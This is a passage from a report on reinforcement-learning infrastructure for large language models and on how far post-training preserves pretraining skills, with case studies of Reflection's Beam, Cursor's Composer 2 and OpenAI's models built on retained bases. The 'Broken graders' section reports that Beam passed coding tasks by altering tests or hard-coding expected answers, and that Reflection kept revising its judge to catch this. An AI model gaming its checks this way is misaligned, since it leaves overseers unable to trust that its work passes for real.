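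Extra chips for rollouts help only while the trainer is waiting for rollouts. Miles keeps finished groups of rollouts in a buffer between the inference servers and the trainer, and the buffer's length shows which side is too slow. An empty buffer means the trainer is idle and the system needs more inference servers, while a full one means rollouts are going stale before the trainer uses them. Reflection found that the right balance changed with the mixture of tasks, and it resized the trainer several times during the run.

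### The characteristic faults

The inference servers and the trainer hold the same weights but run different software. For example, the servers use faster, less precise arithmetic, and small differences in rounding change the model's output probabilities. As a result, the trainer updates a slightly different model from the one that generated the rollouts, and this mismatch can go unnoticed because it doesn't cause a crash.

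Mixture-of-experts models make this much worse because a tiny difference can send a token to a different expert. In Jiang's example, the inference server scores one expert at 0.501 and another at 0.499, while the trainer scores them at 0.498 and 0.502. The two programs choose different experts, so the update changes an expert that wasn't used to generate the token. The usual fix is router replay, in which the server records which experts it chose and the trainer uses the same ones.

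Prime Intellect found that router replay reduced the mismatch by about a factor of ten. However, bugs in router replay can make the trainer follow completely wrong experts. Jiang describes two such bugs, one in which the server numbered the model's layers differently from the trainer and another in which it recorded the wrong copy of an expert. The developers of Miles left router replay off in their GLM-5.2 run. They note that it may do little when rollouts lag, since the lag adds its own mismatches.

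Reflection used router replay and switched some calculations to 32-bit arithmetic, including the model's final layer, which had caused no trouble in 16-bit arithmetic during pretraining. It then measured the remaining difference between the trainer's probabilities and the servers'. Just after a restart, when the rollouts came from the newest weights, the difference was about 40 percent of its size on a typical step. Most of the typical difference therefore seems to come from generating rollouts with older weights, and the rest from the software.

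Text can also change between the two sides. A program that handles a conversation may reformat a tool call or drop the model's earlier reasoning before passing the text on. The trainer would then learn from text that differs from the actual rollout. Miles avoids this by storing the exact tokens the model produced.

#### Slow rollouts and idle chips

Running generation and training together mostly stops slow rollouts from holding up a step, but it makes hardware faults harder to recognise. In pretraining, every chip does the same work, so an idle chip is probably broken, but in reinforcement learning a healthy inference server may be idle while it waits for a tool. Chen and colleagues found that a monitor designed for pretraining would raise false alarms in that case. A monitor that waits until every chip is idle could miss a broken trainer for hours while long rollouts finish.

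The RobustRL system monitors the trainer and the inference servers separately. It treats the trainer as possibly faulty if the trainer's chips do no calculations for five minutes during an update. If an inference server produces no output for a minute, RobustRL sends it a message to see whether it responds. It restarts only the part that failed. In a stress test with a small model and one injected fault every ten steps, chips spent more than 80 percent of the time on useful work, compared with 60 percent under a system designed for pretraining. The benefit shrinks when faults are rare, and the largest test used only 256 chips.

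Reflection recorded 99 failures in its reinforcement learning system, and automation fixed 89 of them. A broken inference server could be replaced while everything else continued, but a trainer failure meant restarting the job from a checkpoint. One fault took out several racks of chips, and the batch lost about 7 percent of its groups. When Nvidia scaled Nemotron 3 Super's reinforcement learning to about 1,000 chips, it had intermittent failures that it had not seen in smaller jobs.

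Most of the software failures occur outside the trainer. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* attributes 56 percent of them to the programs that generate rollouts, 36 percent to sandboxes and tools, and 8 percent to everything else.

#### Broken graders

A model trained against a flawed grader learns to exploit the grader's flaws. For instance, Beam could pass a programming task by changing the tests or writing the expected answers into the program. When the judge detected this, the rollout got no credit for correctness. Beam kept finding new ways to cheat during the run, so Reflection kept updating the judge's instructions and removed tasks that Beam had learned to cheat on.

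Graders can also reject good solutions, for example when a test demands a detail that the task never mentioned. Reflection used AI agents to look for faulty tests. Some agents wrote alternative solutions that followed the instructions and checked whether the tests rejected them. Others tried to get incomplete solutions past the tests.

Graders sometimes stop working, and software that then scores every rollout zero penalises good answers. In *Mellum2 Technical Report*, the software gives zero to an answer it cannot score but retries if the grader is unavailable. Reflection also retried, and if the judge still didn't respond, Reflection counted the rollout as a failure because it preferred losing a good example to rewarding an unchecked one.

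#### Collapse that the loss curve doesn't show

In pretraining, a falling loss means that the model is predicting text better. In reinforcement learning, the loss does not measure how well the model performs because it is computed from advantages, which always average zero within a group of attempts. The average is zero whether the model passes two attempts in eight or six in eight. The loss curve can therefore look healthy while the model gets worse.

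Miles warns that mismatched experts can cause this kind of collapse. Each update is slightly wrong, the next rollouts come from the slightly wrong model, and the errors build up over thousands of steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on failures in reinforcement learning, has separate chapters on collapse, failures caused by the reward, and gradual drift.

Engineers need to watch other measurements. Reflection tracked the size of the updates, the length of the answers, the gap between the trainer's and the servers' probabilities, and how predictable the model's tokens were. It also regularly tested the model on tasks kept out of training. A change in what the model writes can also cause what looks like a hardware problem. Some of Beam's outputs, including repetitive ones, sent too many tokens to a few experts, and the chips holding those experts ran out of memory. These rollouts were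 within the length limit, so the engineers had to monitor the experts as well.

### Josh McGrath on moving parts

Josh McGrath, a post-training researcher at OpenAI, worked on pretraining data before joining the company. In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025), McGrath said the number of moving parts in a reinforcement learning run is "just a lot higher" than in pretraining, but would not commit to a factor of ten when the interviewer suggested it.

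McGrath explained that pretraining sends tokens to many machines, gets back a single number (the loss), and runs backpropagation. In reinforcement learning, each task can have its own grading setup, which adds infrastructure to maintain. According to Latent Space's notes on the episode, outside partners supply some of the parts.

The practical difficulty in watching a run is understanding other people's code. McGrath described seeing something wrong at half past midnight and having to work out quickly what an unfamiliar part of the system did. It made little difference whether the code came from inside or outside the company. McGrath relied heavily on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for this, which suggests that AI tools could make up for some lost experience.

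McGrath also said that people who can do both distributed systems and machine learning research are hard to find, and that a project's bottleneck may move between the two several times. A frontier pretraining team needs that combination too. However, McGrath works on post-training and did not give counts of components or faults in the interview. Pretraining has fewer kinds of components, but GPT-4.5's builders also had to trace faults through code that other people had written.

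The published accounts bear out the main point. Running the loop takes several skills that pretraining does not need:

- **Serving a model at high volume.** Engineers have to fit thousands of rollouts into the servers' memory and stop long inputs from delaying the writing of new tokens. Prime Intellect reports that its servers sometimes read four tokens of new input for each token they write, so it can give the two jobs to separate chips.
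- **Running sandboxes safely.** A model with unrestricted internet access could damage outside systems or look up answers. Reflection built a filter that controls which sites each sandbox can reach.
- **Building tasks and graders.** Each task needs clear instructions, a working environment, and a test that the model can't cheat.
- **Balancing generation and training.** Engineers decide how many chips to give each job and how old a rollout may be.
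- **Keeping two copies of the model consistent.** The team has to move the weights between different layouts and make both sides calculate nearly the same probabilities.

### Whether reinforcement learning needs a smaller cluster

Reinforcement learning might need a smaller tightly linked cluster than pretraining, because the inference servers, unlike the trainer, don't have to run synchronously. If so, engineers would get less practice with large synchronous jobs, and inspectors would find the training harder to spot.

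The engineering papers support this for the trainer. Reflection used at most 1,920 chips for its trainer, less than a third of the 6,144 it used for pretraining. Miles ran both the trainer and the inference servers for a larger model on only 64 chips. These numbers partly reflect how quickly the developers wanted to finish, since a pretraining run could also use fewer chips for longer. But a bigger trainer would not have helped Reflection unless it also had more rollouts to train on.

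However, the system as a whole is no smaller than one for pretraining. Reflection used about 10,500 chips for reinforcement learning, 70 percent more than for pretraining. Each inference server also needs fast links between its chips. Prime Intellect often spreads one server over 32 chips or more, still far fewer than a frontier pretraining cluster has.

How quickly the servers need new weights limits how far apart they can be. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes a system that spreads rollouts over several clusters with a 20-gigabit link between them, 80 times slower than the network inside each cluster. Beam's weights take up about a terabyte, so sending one copy over that link would take nearly seven minutes. This is longer than a training step in the Miles or Prime Intellect runs, and distant servers would fall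 further behind. Router replay adds to the traffic, and Prime Intellect reports that it takes tens of gigabits a second in large systems.

One way round this is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, a method called LoRA. Jiang's version for Kimi-K2-Thinking has about 32 billion extra weights, compared with 1.04 trillion in the model. In 16-bit form, they would cross the same link in about 26 seconds. But keeping the extra weights separate may slow the servers.

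Reflection put its trainer and its main inference servers on the same kind of fast-linked racks, and spread only the sandboxes widely. Separating the trainer from the inference servers is therefore possible but inconvenient. An inspector who looked only for thousands of tightly linked chips would probably have noticed Beam's run, but might miss a run whose developer accepted the delays and split it over several sites.

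### Pretraining skills that reinforcement learning exercises

Reflection used the same core software, Unicron, for pretraining and reinforcement learning. In both, it handles the model's calculations, splits them across the chips, and applies the updates. Reinforcement learning on a retained model would therefore keep some of the most important pretraining code in use. The table applies the checklist of pretraining skills to a run of Beam's size.

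| Pretraining skill | In reinforcement learning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a large run from small ones | Partly exercised | Engineers do trial runs before the main one, but the model's size is already fixed, so they don't need scaling laws to choose it. |
| Preparing pretraining data | Not exercised | Engineers build tasks and graders instead of filtering and mixing trillions of tokens. They do still remove duplicates. |
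| Choosing the architecture and training settings | Partly exercised | Engineers choose learning rates and number formats, but the retained model fixes the architecture. |
| Splitting the model over thousands of chips | Exercised | Beam's trainer split the model over up to 1,920 chips, with the software that Reflection used for pretraining. |
| Surviving hardware failure in synchronous training | Partly exercised | The trainer is synchronous and restarts from checkpoints, but most of the chips generate rollouts and can fail separately. |
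| Finding numerical faults from the loss curve | Partly exercised | Engineers often hunt for numerical faults, but mainly by comparing probabilities, because the loss says little about the model's health. |

A smaller run, such as one using Miles on 64 chips, teaches a team how to split a large model but gives it little experience of the hardware failures that interrupt a job on thousands of chips. Chen and colleagues cite about 3,000 interruptions a week on a pretraining cluster of 100,000 chips, and 8.8 a week on an inference cluster of 4,000. The rate per chip is about 14 times as high in pretraining. Even a large reinforcement learning system consists mostly of inference servers, so it may provide less practice with failures than its size suggests.

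Reinforcement learning gives engineers the least practice in scaling up pretraining. It leaves the model's size unchanged, so they don't encounter the instabilities that appeared when Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra at a new size. During reinforcement learning, Reflection also froze the router and the biases that balance the load between experts. This removed the problem that had troubled Trinity Large's developers, so Reflection's engineers got no practice in solving it. A team that did only reinforcement learning for several years would probably be better prepared to repeat an old pretraining run than to design a larger one.

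## Cursor's Composer 2: further training of another company's model

A pretraining-only rule would also let the owner of a retained model resume next-token training on new text (continued pretraining). Cursor, an American company that makes an AI programming tool, built Composer 2 this way in 2026, then added large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor started from finished weights that another company had pretrained, so Composer 2 is a close commercial parallel to work on a retained model under a cap.

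### The base model and Cursor's share of the compute

Cursor released Composer 2 on March 19, 2026 without naming the model underneath it. A developer then found a reference to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in Cursor's server responses, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Moonshot confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 in a post (reproduced in Willison, 2026), adding that Cursor had a commercial agreement and accessed the model through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*.

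The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 as the base, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights that uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor compared it with two other open models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It tested all three on knowledge of programming libraries, reconstructing a file after many edits, and predicting Cursor's own code. Cursor also considered how well each model would run in its product.

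Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the work came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports this as a quarter of the pretraining, while Particle.news reports it as a quarter of the final model's training compute. The second reading fits better with Cursor's *Composer* product page, which states that 85 percent of the compute for the next version, Composer 2.5, went into additional training and reinforcement learning. Cursor has not explained how it counted, for example whether the total includes generating rollouts.

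If Cursor added a share *s* of the total compute, its further training used *s* / (1 − *s*) times as much compute as the base. The ratio is 3 for Composer 2 and about 5.7 for Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi weights. The owner of the hypothetical Model M, which used 5×10^25 FLOP of pretraining, would need another 1.5×10^26 FLOP, or about 1.7 million H100-days, to match Composer 2's ratio. A pretraining-only rule would allow all of this further training, while a total-compute rule with a cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow only a third of it.

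### Continued pretraining on code

Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large mixture of text, mostly code. Most of the compute went into sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase used sequences of up to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle long files and conversations. Finally, Cursor briefly fine-tuned the model on selected programming tasks. The run used Nvidia's B300 chips and 8-bit arithmetic. Cursor's report doesn't give the number of chips or training tokens.

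During the run, the loss on Cursor's own code fell steadily. The engineers also tested whether a lower loss at this stage would lead to a better model after reinforcement learning. They gave three copies of a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights, different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each copy through the same short fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning run. The copies with lower loss earned higher rewards. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, draws the same conclusion for the method as a whole, but three copies of one small model are weak evidence for a model 35 times as large.

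One small part of Composer 2 started from random weights. Cursor added layers that predict tokens further ahead, which speeds up the finished model, and trained them to copy the main model's predictions.

Much of the engineering went into splitting the work over the chips. If two chips each took half of a long text, the chip with the second half would do three times as much work comparing tokens, because each token has to be compared with every earlier one. Cursor instead cut the text into four equal parts, which require work in the ratio 1:3:5:7. One chip takes the first and last parts and the other takes the middle two, so both do the same amount.

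Cursor switched to Muon for Composer 2.5, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Muon is the update method that had caused instability in Step 3.5 Flash. It needs each table of weights in one piece, but each table is split across chips. Cursor's software gathers the pieces, does the calculation and sends the results back. It works on other tables while it waits for the network. The whole step takes 0.2 seconds on the trillion-weight model. A team pretraining a large model with Muon would have to solve the same problem.

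### Reinforcement learning across continents

Cursor then trained Composer 2 on programming tasks in copies of its own product, using the same loop of rollouts, graders and updates that Reflection used for Beam. Fireworks AI ran the inference servers, which is part of the hardest new work in reinforcement learning, so Cursor's engineers concentrated on the trainer, the sandboxes and the tasks.

The job used chips in three regions, with inference servers in the United States and Europe. After each update, the trainer uploaded only the changes in the weights to ordinary cloud storage, and each inference cluster downloaded them. For a model with a trillion weights, the changes came to a few gigabytes. Five gigabytes would cross a 20-gigabit link in two seconds, while a full copy of Beam's weights would take nearly seven minutes. Sending only the changes removes most of the delay that makes distant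 servers inconvenient, and an inspector looking for one large site could more easily miss a run spread out this way.

The servers used 4-bit arithmetic for speed, and the trainer had to match them. When the engineers converted numbers to 4 bits with a fast approximate division, training diverged after about a hundred steps. The same shortcut had never caused trouble in the 8-bit format. Pretraining engineers do similar debugging when a loss curve goes wrong.

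| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3 | 36.0 | 61.3 | – |
| CursorBench 3.1, harder tasks | – | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

These scores are percentages from Cursor's own runs, and the CursorBench tasks come from the work of Cursor's engineers. On CursorBench 3, the further training took Kimi K2.5 from far behind the leading models to a score between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9). The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing, is less certain because Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 with its own setup.

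Cursor did not publish the gains from each stage separately. It had scaled up reinforcement learning more than 20-fold for Composer 1.5, and eWeek reports that Cursor credited the improvement from 1.5 to 2 to its first continued pretraining run. However, Cursor has not published a comparison of the full-size model with and without continued pretraining.

### How close continued pretraining comes to pretraining

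Like Composer 2, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next went through continued pretraining on code before its later stages of training, according to *Codex app bypasses Cursor, VS Code on Mac*. For engineers, continued pretraining is the kind of further training most like pretraining. It is synchronous, the loss shows whether the model is learning, and the data loader has to supply enormous amounts of well-shuffled text. A bad chip or a faulty batch of text causes the same trouble as in pretraining.

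The engineers still get no experience of the beginning of a run. K2-V2's loss spikes came mostly in the first 40 percent of training, a period that a model like Kimi K2.5 has already been through. Moonshot had also chosen the number of weights, the number of experts and the way the router works, so Cursor didn't have to test whether an untried design would stay stable. Cursor chose its mixture of text for a model that had already learned languages, science and a good deal of programming, whereas Meta had to decide how much of each to include in Llama 3's training from the start.

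Ordinary fine-tuning is much further from pretraining, since most of the work goes into the examples. Cursor reports that for Grok 4.6, a later model it worked on, the team had the previous Grok write new example answers and used other models to filter out bad ones. This work requires skill in choosing examples, judging answers and noticing when the model has learned unwanted behavior.

The computation is small even for a very large model. Fine-tuning a model the size of Kimi K2.5 on 3 billion tokens takes about 6×10^20 FLOP by the rule of thumb, or about 7 H100-days. A cluster of 256 H100s would finish in about 40 minutes. At Llama 3's rate of hardware failure, a cluster of that size would be interrupted unexpectedly about once every eight days, so most fine-tuning runs would finish without an interruption.

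| Pretraining skill | Continued pretraining at Cursor's scale | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a large run from small ones | Partly exercised: small models show whether more training helps, but the size is fixed | Barely exercised, because a failed run is cheap to repeat |
| Preparing pretraining data | Partly exercised: large datasets, but on top of an existing mixture | Not exercised |
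| Choosing the architecture and training settings | Partly exercised: settings only | Barely exercised |
| Splitting the model over thousands of chips | Exercised | Exercised on far fewer chips |
| Surviving hardware failure in synchronous training | Exercised if the run is large enough | Rarely exercised |
| Finding numerical faults from the loss curve | Mostly exercised, without the unstable early period | Rarely exercised |

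The entry on hardware failure depends on how many chips Composer 2's training used, which Cursor has not disclosed. In October 2025, Cursor's software for the first Composer could spread training over thousands of chips, according to a company description that Willison quotes, but that doesn't establish how many were used for Composer 2.

### From Composer 2 to Grok

In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. Cursor said it had wanted to push its training much further but was "bottlenecked by compute", and that it would now use xAI's Colossus data centers. When Composer 2.5 came out, Cursor said it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

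Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, gave more detail at a company conference in June. He described a general-purpose model with 1.5 trillion weights, trained from scratch on more than 100,000 chips, and said it would be out within weeks, according to the Chinese outlet 智东西 in *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026). The day before the conference, SpaceX had announced that it was buying Cursor. The purchase closed in August for $60 billion, according to *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026). Cursor (2026) said it would have access to the largest fleet of AI chips in the world.

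The model Truell described was probably Grok 4.5, which came out in July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it a model "that we trained jointly with SpaceXAI" and Cursor's first for more than software engineering. The training included trillions of tokens of Cursor's data from programmers' use of its tool. The chip counts don't quite match, though. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300s, while Truell described more than 100,000 chips. Cursor's announcement also does not repeat the words "from scratch".

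It is also unclear who did the pretraining. Cursor later wrote that Grok 4.6 had "a longer supplemental training run than Grok 4.5", which suggests that Grok 4.5 also had a supplemental run on top of an earlier base. Cursor's data may have been added during that run. In that case, Cursor's engineers might have further trained a base that SpaceXAI's staff had pretrained, as they did with Kimi K2.5. Grok 4.7 started from a new, larger base, and Cursor again describes the training as joint without saying who built the base.

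### Transfer, hiring and borrowed infrastructure

Cursor went from its first continued pretraining run to a share in a frontier model in about four months. This could be evidence that further training prepares a team for pretraining, but the timing fits other explanations better.

Cursor and SpaceX announced their partnership in April, and Truell reported in June that the training goals had been met. Two months is very little time for a new team to design, test and train a model with 1.5 trillion weights. OpenAI's team prepared for about a year before it started training GPT-4.5. SpaceXAI had already trained several generations of Grok on its own chips, and it may well have had the design, the pretraining software or even part of the training run ready before Cursor joined. Cursor has not said whose pretraining software the project used.

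Staff are also hard to separate. *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists 54 contributors, some of whom had pretraining experience. Niklas Muennighoff and Federico Cassano, for example, co-authored papers on StarCoder and StarCoder 2, open code models that their developers had trained from scratch. Those models were far smaller than Kimi K2.5, but Cursor had hired people with some pretraining experience before it trained Composer 2. Tech Newsday's *SpaceX partners with Cursor to expand AI coding efforts* reports that SpaceX had also hired former engineering leads from Cursor by April.

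Cursor said a shortage of chips had kept it from going further sooner, and did not mention a shortage of skill. A company has reasons to blame chips rather than skill, but the claim is plausible, because Cursor's team had already kept a trillion-weight model training stably. The team could also have copied much of a known design, as Arcee did.

For a halt, it matters more whether people who have already pretrained a frontier model would keep their skills by doing work like Cursor's. That is probably easier than learning to pretrain for the first time, which Cursor's team partly had to do. But Cursor's engineers moved on to Grok within months, using current chips and working alongside people who had recently pretrained a model. A team coming out of a halt of several years would have neither advantage.

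## OpenAI from 2024 to 2026: new models from a retained base

Cursor's engineers moved from Composer 2 to Grok within months, too quickly to show what a long break does to a team's skills. OpenAI's case is longer. Between May 2024 and April 2026, according to outside reports, OpenAI made most of its leading models by further training one older base model, while its rivals kept pretraining larger ones. It then released a model on a new base. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on a cap, but it is only a rough stand-in because no law forced OpenAI to do this and its engineers never gave up pretraining entirely.

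### The models built on GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, four months later. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the GPT-4o base. By their account, post-training alone drove 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models.

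SemiAnalysis had made a related claim on November 28, 2025, when Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that since GPT-4o, OpenAI had "not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run" that it deployed broadly for a new frontier model. OpenAI did complete a very large run in that period, for GPT-4.5. It released that model in February 2025 but withdrew it from its API in July, so GPT-4.5 arguably doesn't count as broadly deployed.

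SemiAnalysis named no source for either claim, and each supported an argument it was making. The November article promoted Google's AI chips, called TPUs, as a rival to Nvidia's. The January article defended SemiAnalysis's view, held since June 2025, that scaling up reinforcement learning was the main route to better models.

Even if the claims are right, OpenAI probably changed the GPT-4o base. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI gathers data from its many post-training projects and uses it for mid-training, another name for continued pretraining. Some of the further training on the old base was therefore of the kind closest to pretraining.

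The gains were large. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that its models had gone from about hundredth place in programming contests to the top five in a year. In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts compare a model's work with a human professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, matched or beat the professional about 71 percent of the time, according to Kourabi and Patel. If these models did start from GPT-4o, the owner of a retained model could expect a good deal of progress under a rule that caps only pretraining.

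### What Mark Chen said about pretraining

A few days after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Chen (2025) said on the Core Memory podcast, in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, that OpenAI had spent the last half year "supercharging" its pretraining and "building that muscle of pre-training". It had put together a "superstar team" and made sure that every important part of pretraining got attention. Chen thought that OpenAI could now easily compete with Gemini 3 on pretraining, and said that it had internal models at Gemini 3's level.

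These remarks confirm that OpenAI's leaders thought pretraining needed more people and attention from about mid-2025, but not that any run had failed or that GPT-5 used the GPT-4o base. The word "muscle" might imply that the company had let a skill weaken, but it could also describe expanding a team that was always competent.

Palazzolo wrote in The Information's *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining, and that improvements in pretraining had made Gemini 3 so good. Sam Altman had told researchers to expect "rough vibes". Less than six weeks after SemiAnalysis's November claim, Kourabi and Patel wrote that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, but they didn't describe the problems or the fix.

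### The return to a new base

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, codenamed "Spud", on April 23, 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). In an interview shortly before the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Spud "a new base" and "a new pretrain", and said that about two years of research had gone into it (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes the base as the company's first "fully retrained" one since GPT-4.5.

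GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent on GDPval, about 14 points above GPT-5.2. It also scored 82.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and 58.6 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software fixes. According to The Next Web, it beat GPT-5.4 on the tests OpenAI reported while using fewer tokens and running at the same speed per token.

The new base accounts for only part of this, since OpenAI was also improving its post-training. Brockman argued that the stages of training multiply one another, because a better base already knows more and makes fewer mistakes, so it learns faster during reinforcement learning. If so, an old base would be a growing handicap for a developer under a cap, though OpenAI has not published a comparison that would show how large.

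Brockman also gave a reason to doubt that every model before GPT-5.5 was built on GPT-4o. Asked why OpenAI's models had improved so sharply in December 2025, he said "a lot of it is about the better base models" and described the jump as a taste of what would come in 2026. GPT-5.2 came out that month, and Kourabi and Patel count it among the models on the GPT-4o base. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had improved the old base with continued pretraining, which is consistent with The Next Web's phrase "fully retrained". OpenAI may instead have pretrained a smaller new model in 2025, or SemiAnalysis may have been wrong about the later GPT-5 models.

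| Date | Event | Evidence about the base |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | New base, according to Patel and colleagues |
| September 2024 | o1 (preview) | GPT-4o, according to Kourabi and Patel |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | New and larger base, which OpenAI's engineers have described in public |
| April 2025 | o3 | GPT-4o, according to Kourabi and Patel |
| About June 2025 | OpenAI begins its push on pretraining | Chen, on the Core Memory podcast |
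| August 2025 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o, according to Kourabi and Patel |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Disputed: GPT-4o according to Kourabi and Patel, but Brockman credited better base models |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | New base, which Brockman confirmed |

OpenAI announced another flagship model, Astra, in September 2026. Whether Astra has another new base does not affect how long OpenAI took to return to pretraining.

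### Why OpenAI went so long without a new base

Lost practice is the explanation that matters most for a halt. Chen's "muscle" remark and description of the work both fit it. Building a big model depends on many small gains in the speed of the code and on getting the arithmetic right. Chen called this "a deep engineering practice" that a company needs in order to use so many chips.

The dates don't fit this explanation very well, however. GPT-4.5 came out about three or four months before Chen's push began. Few engineers would lose their skills in that time, and the team had just finished the largest run in the company's history. If OpenAI lost something, it was more likely momentum than skill. With no successor to GPT-4.5 to work on, people may have moved to other projects.

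Some of them may have left the company. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire many of OpenAI's researchers. Chen said that Meta approached half of Chen's direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them declined. Meta did hire others. As research chief, Chen had reason to play down departures, and the account doesn't separate pretraining staff from the rest. Meta's recruiting effort also came more than a year after GPT-4o, so it can't explain the start of the gap.

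A shortage of compute is a better explanation. OpenAI has never had enough chips for everything it wants to do, and Brockman said that dividing them was getting harder. Chen said that more of OpenAI's compute goes into exploratory research than into training the final models. From 2024, a lot of the company's effort went into reasoning. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen recalled that this took "a lot of steering" because colleagues asked why they should try something else when pretraining plus post-training already worked. Pretraining then had to compete with reasoning for chips and good people.

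Larger pretraining runs also looked like poor value at the time. GPT-4.5 was far bigger than GPT-4o, but reasoning models built on smaller bases beat it on many tests. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that reasoning gave developers comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, predicted in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that 2025 would be the year of reasoning.

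McGrew thought pretraining still worked. Its returns are log-linear, so each equal step in performance takes several times as much compute as the step before. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and its next gains still took relatively little compute. McGrew told followers that pretraining was "waiting for reasoning to catch up", meaning that developers would return to it once the next step in reasoning took as much compute as the next step in pretraining.

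OpenAI's rivals faced the same curves, yet Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google all gained significantly from larger pretraining runs in the same period. Weak returns can explain why OpenAI didn't follow GPT-4.5 with something bigger in early 2025, but not why Google did so much better with pretraining by November.

OpenAI may have put off its next large model until its new hardware worked reliably. GPT-4.5's builders described how often chips fail when a generation is new, and OpenAI was moving to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, which link 72 chips in a single rack. AI News' *GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's most capable agentic AI model yet* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 together with these systems. Brockman had spent most of the previous 18 months on the company's chip infrastructure and on helping the teams that write training software prepare for big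 runs.

Patel and colleagues make the hardware argument more strongly. They call pretraining the hardest challenge for AI hardware and contrast Google, which trained Gemini 3 entirely on its own chips, with OpenAI. But xAI pretrained larger models on Nvidia chips, so the chips can't have been an insurmountable obstacle.

OpenAI's decision to devote chips and attention to reasoning explains the most, including why the gap began, why GPT-4.5 had no successor, and why the company changed course quickly once its leaders decided that pretraining mattered again. New hardware probably lengthened the gap. There is little direct evidence that lost skill contributed, and the public record isn't detailed enough to separate its effect from those of the other causes.

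### Whether OpenAI ever stopped

OpenAI never stopped pretraining, which counts against treating it as a warning about lost skills. Brockman's 18 months of work on big runs started around October 2024, when GPT-4.5 was still in progress, and the two years of research for Spud would have started around the time of GPT-4o. OpenAI also has a standing pretraining organisation, which Chen described in June 2026 as one of three main branches of its research, alongside reinforcement learning and a branch for alignment and post-training. Chen rejected the idea that pretraining was dead, saying that people had often claimed this before and that engineers had always found a way past the obstacles.

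The recovery was also fast. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about eleven months after Chen's push began, and that time included both pretraining and post-training. GPT-4.5 took about two years from the start of the project. Eleven months would be quick even for a team that had kept in practice, although the push drew on earlier research. If lost skill delayed OpenAI at all, the delay was probably well under a year.

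OpenAI's history shows that a company can neglect pretraining for a while, in an industry that is still doing it, and then catch up. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants a halt to preserve the ability to restart, and mildly worrying for anyone who wants that ability to fade. But it is weak evidence for either side, because a legal cap would change nearly all the conditions under which OpenAI caught up.

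### How a legal cap would differ

Under a worldwide cap, nobody could do a large pretraining run, so a later restart would be slower than OpenAI's. OpenAI's engineers completed GPT-4.5 during the gap, which gave them recent experience of a frontier-sized run. Under a cap, the same team could practise only on runs below the limit, where loss spikes and hardware failures are rarer. It would also be hard to justify paying for a large pretraining organisation whose work the company could never release. There would also be no equivalent of Gemini 3, whose success gave OpenAI evidence that pretraining could still improve models and a reason to hurry. The old models would still be proof that runs of their size work, but not that larger runs would.

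After a worldwide halt, a developer also could not hire people with recent practice, because every company would be recruiting from the same group of people, none of whom had done a frontier run in years. That would further slow a restart. Chen described a pool of talented people whom every company knows about, and said that recruiting from it is one of the key ingredients of a good AI lab. People bring their skills with them when they change companies. Patel and colleagues credit Anthropic's success with Google's chips partly to the former Google compiler experts on its staff (a compiler is the program that translates a model's calculations into instructions for a chip). If only some countries adopted the cap, recruiting could instead speed a restart, because a developer could hire from countries where large runs had continued.

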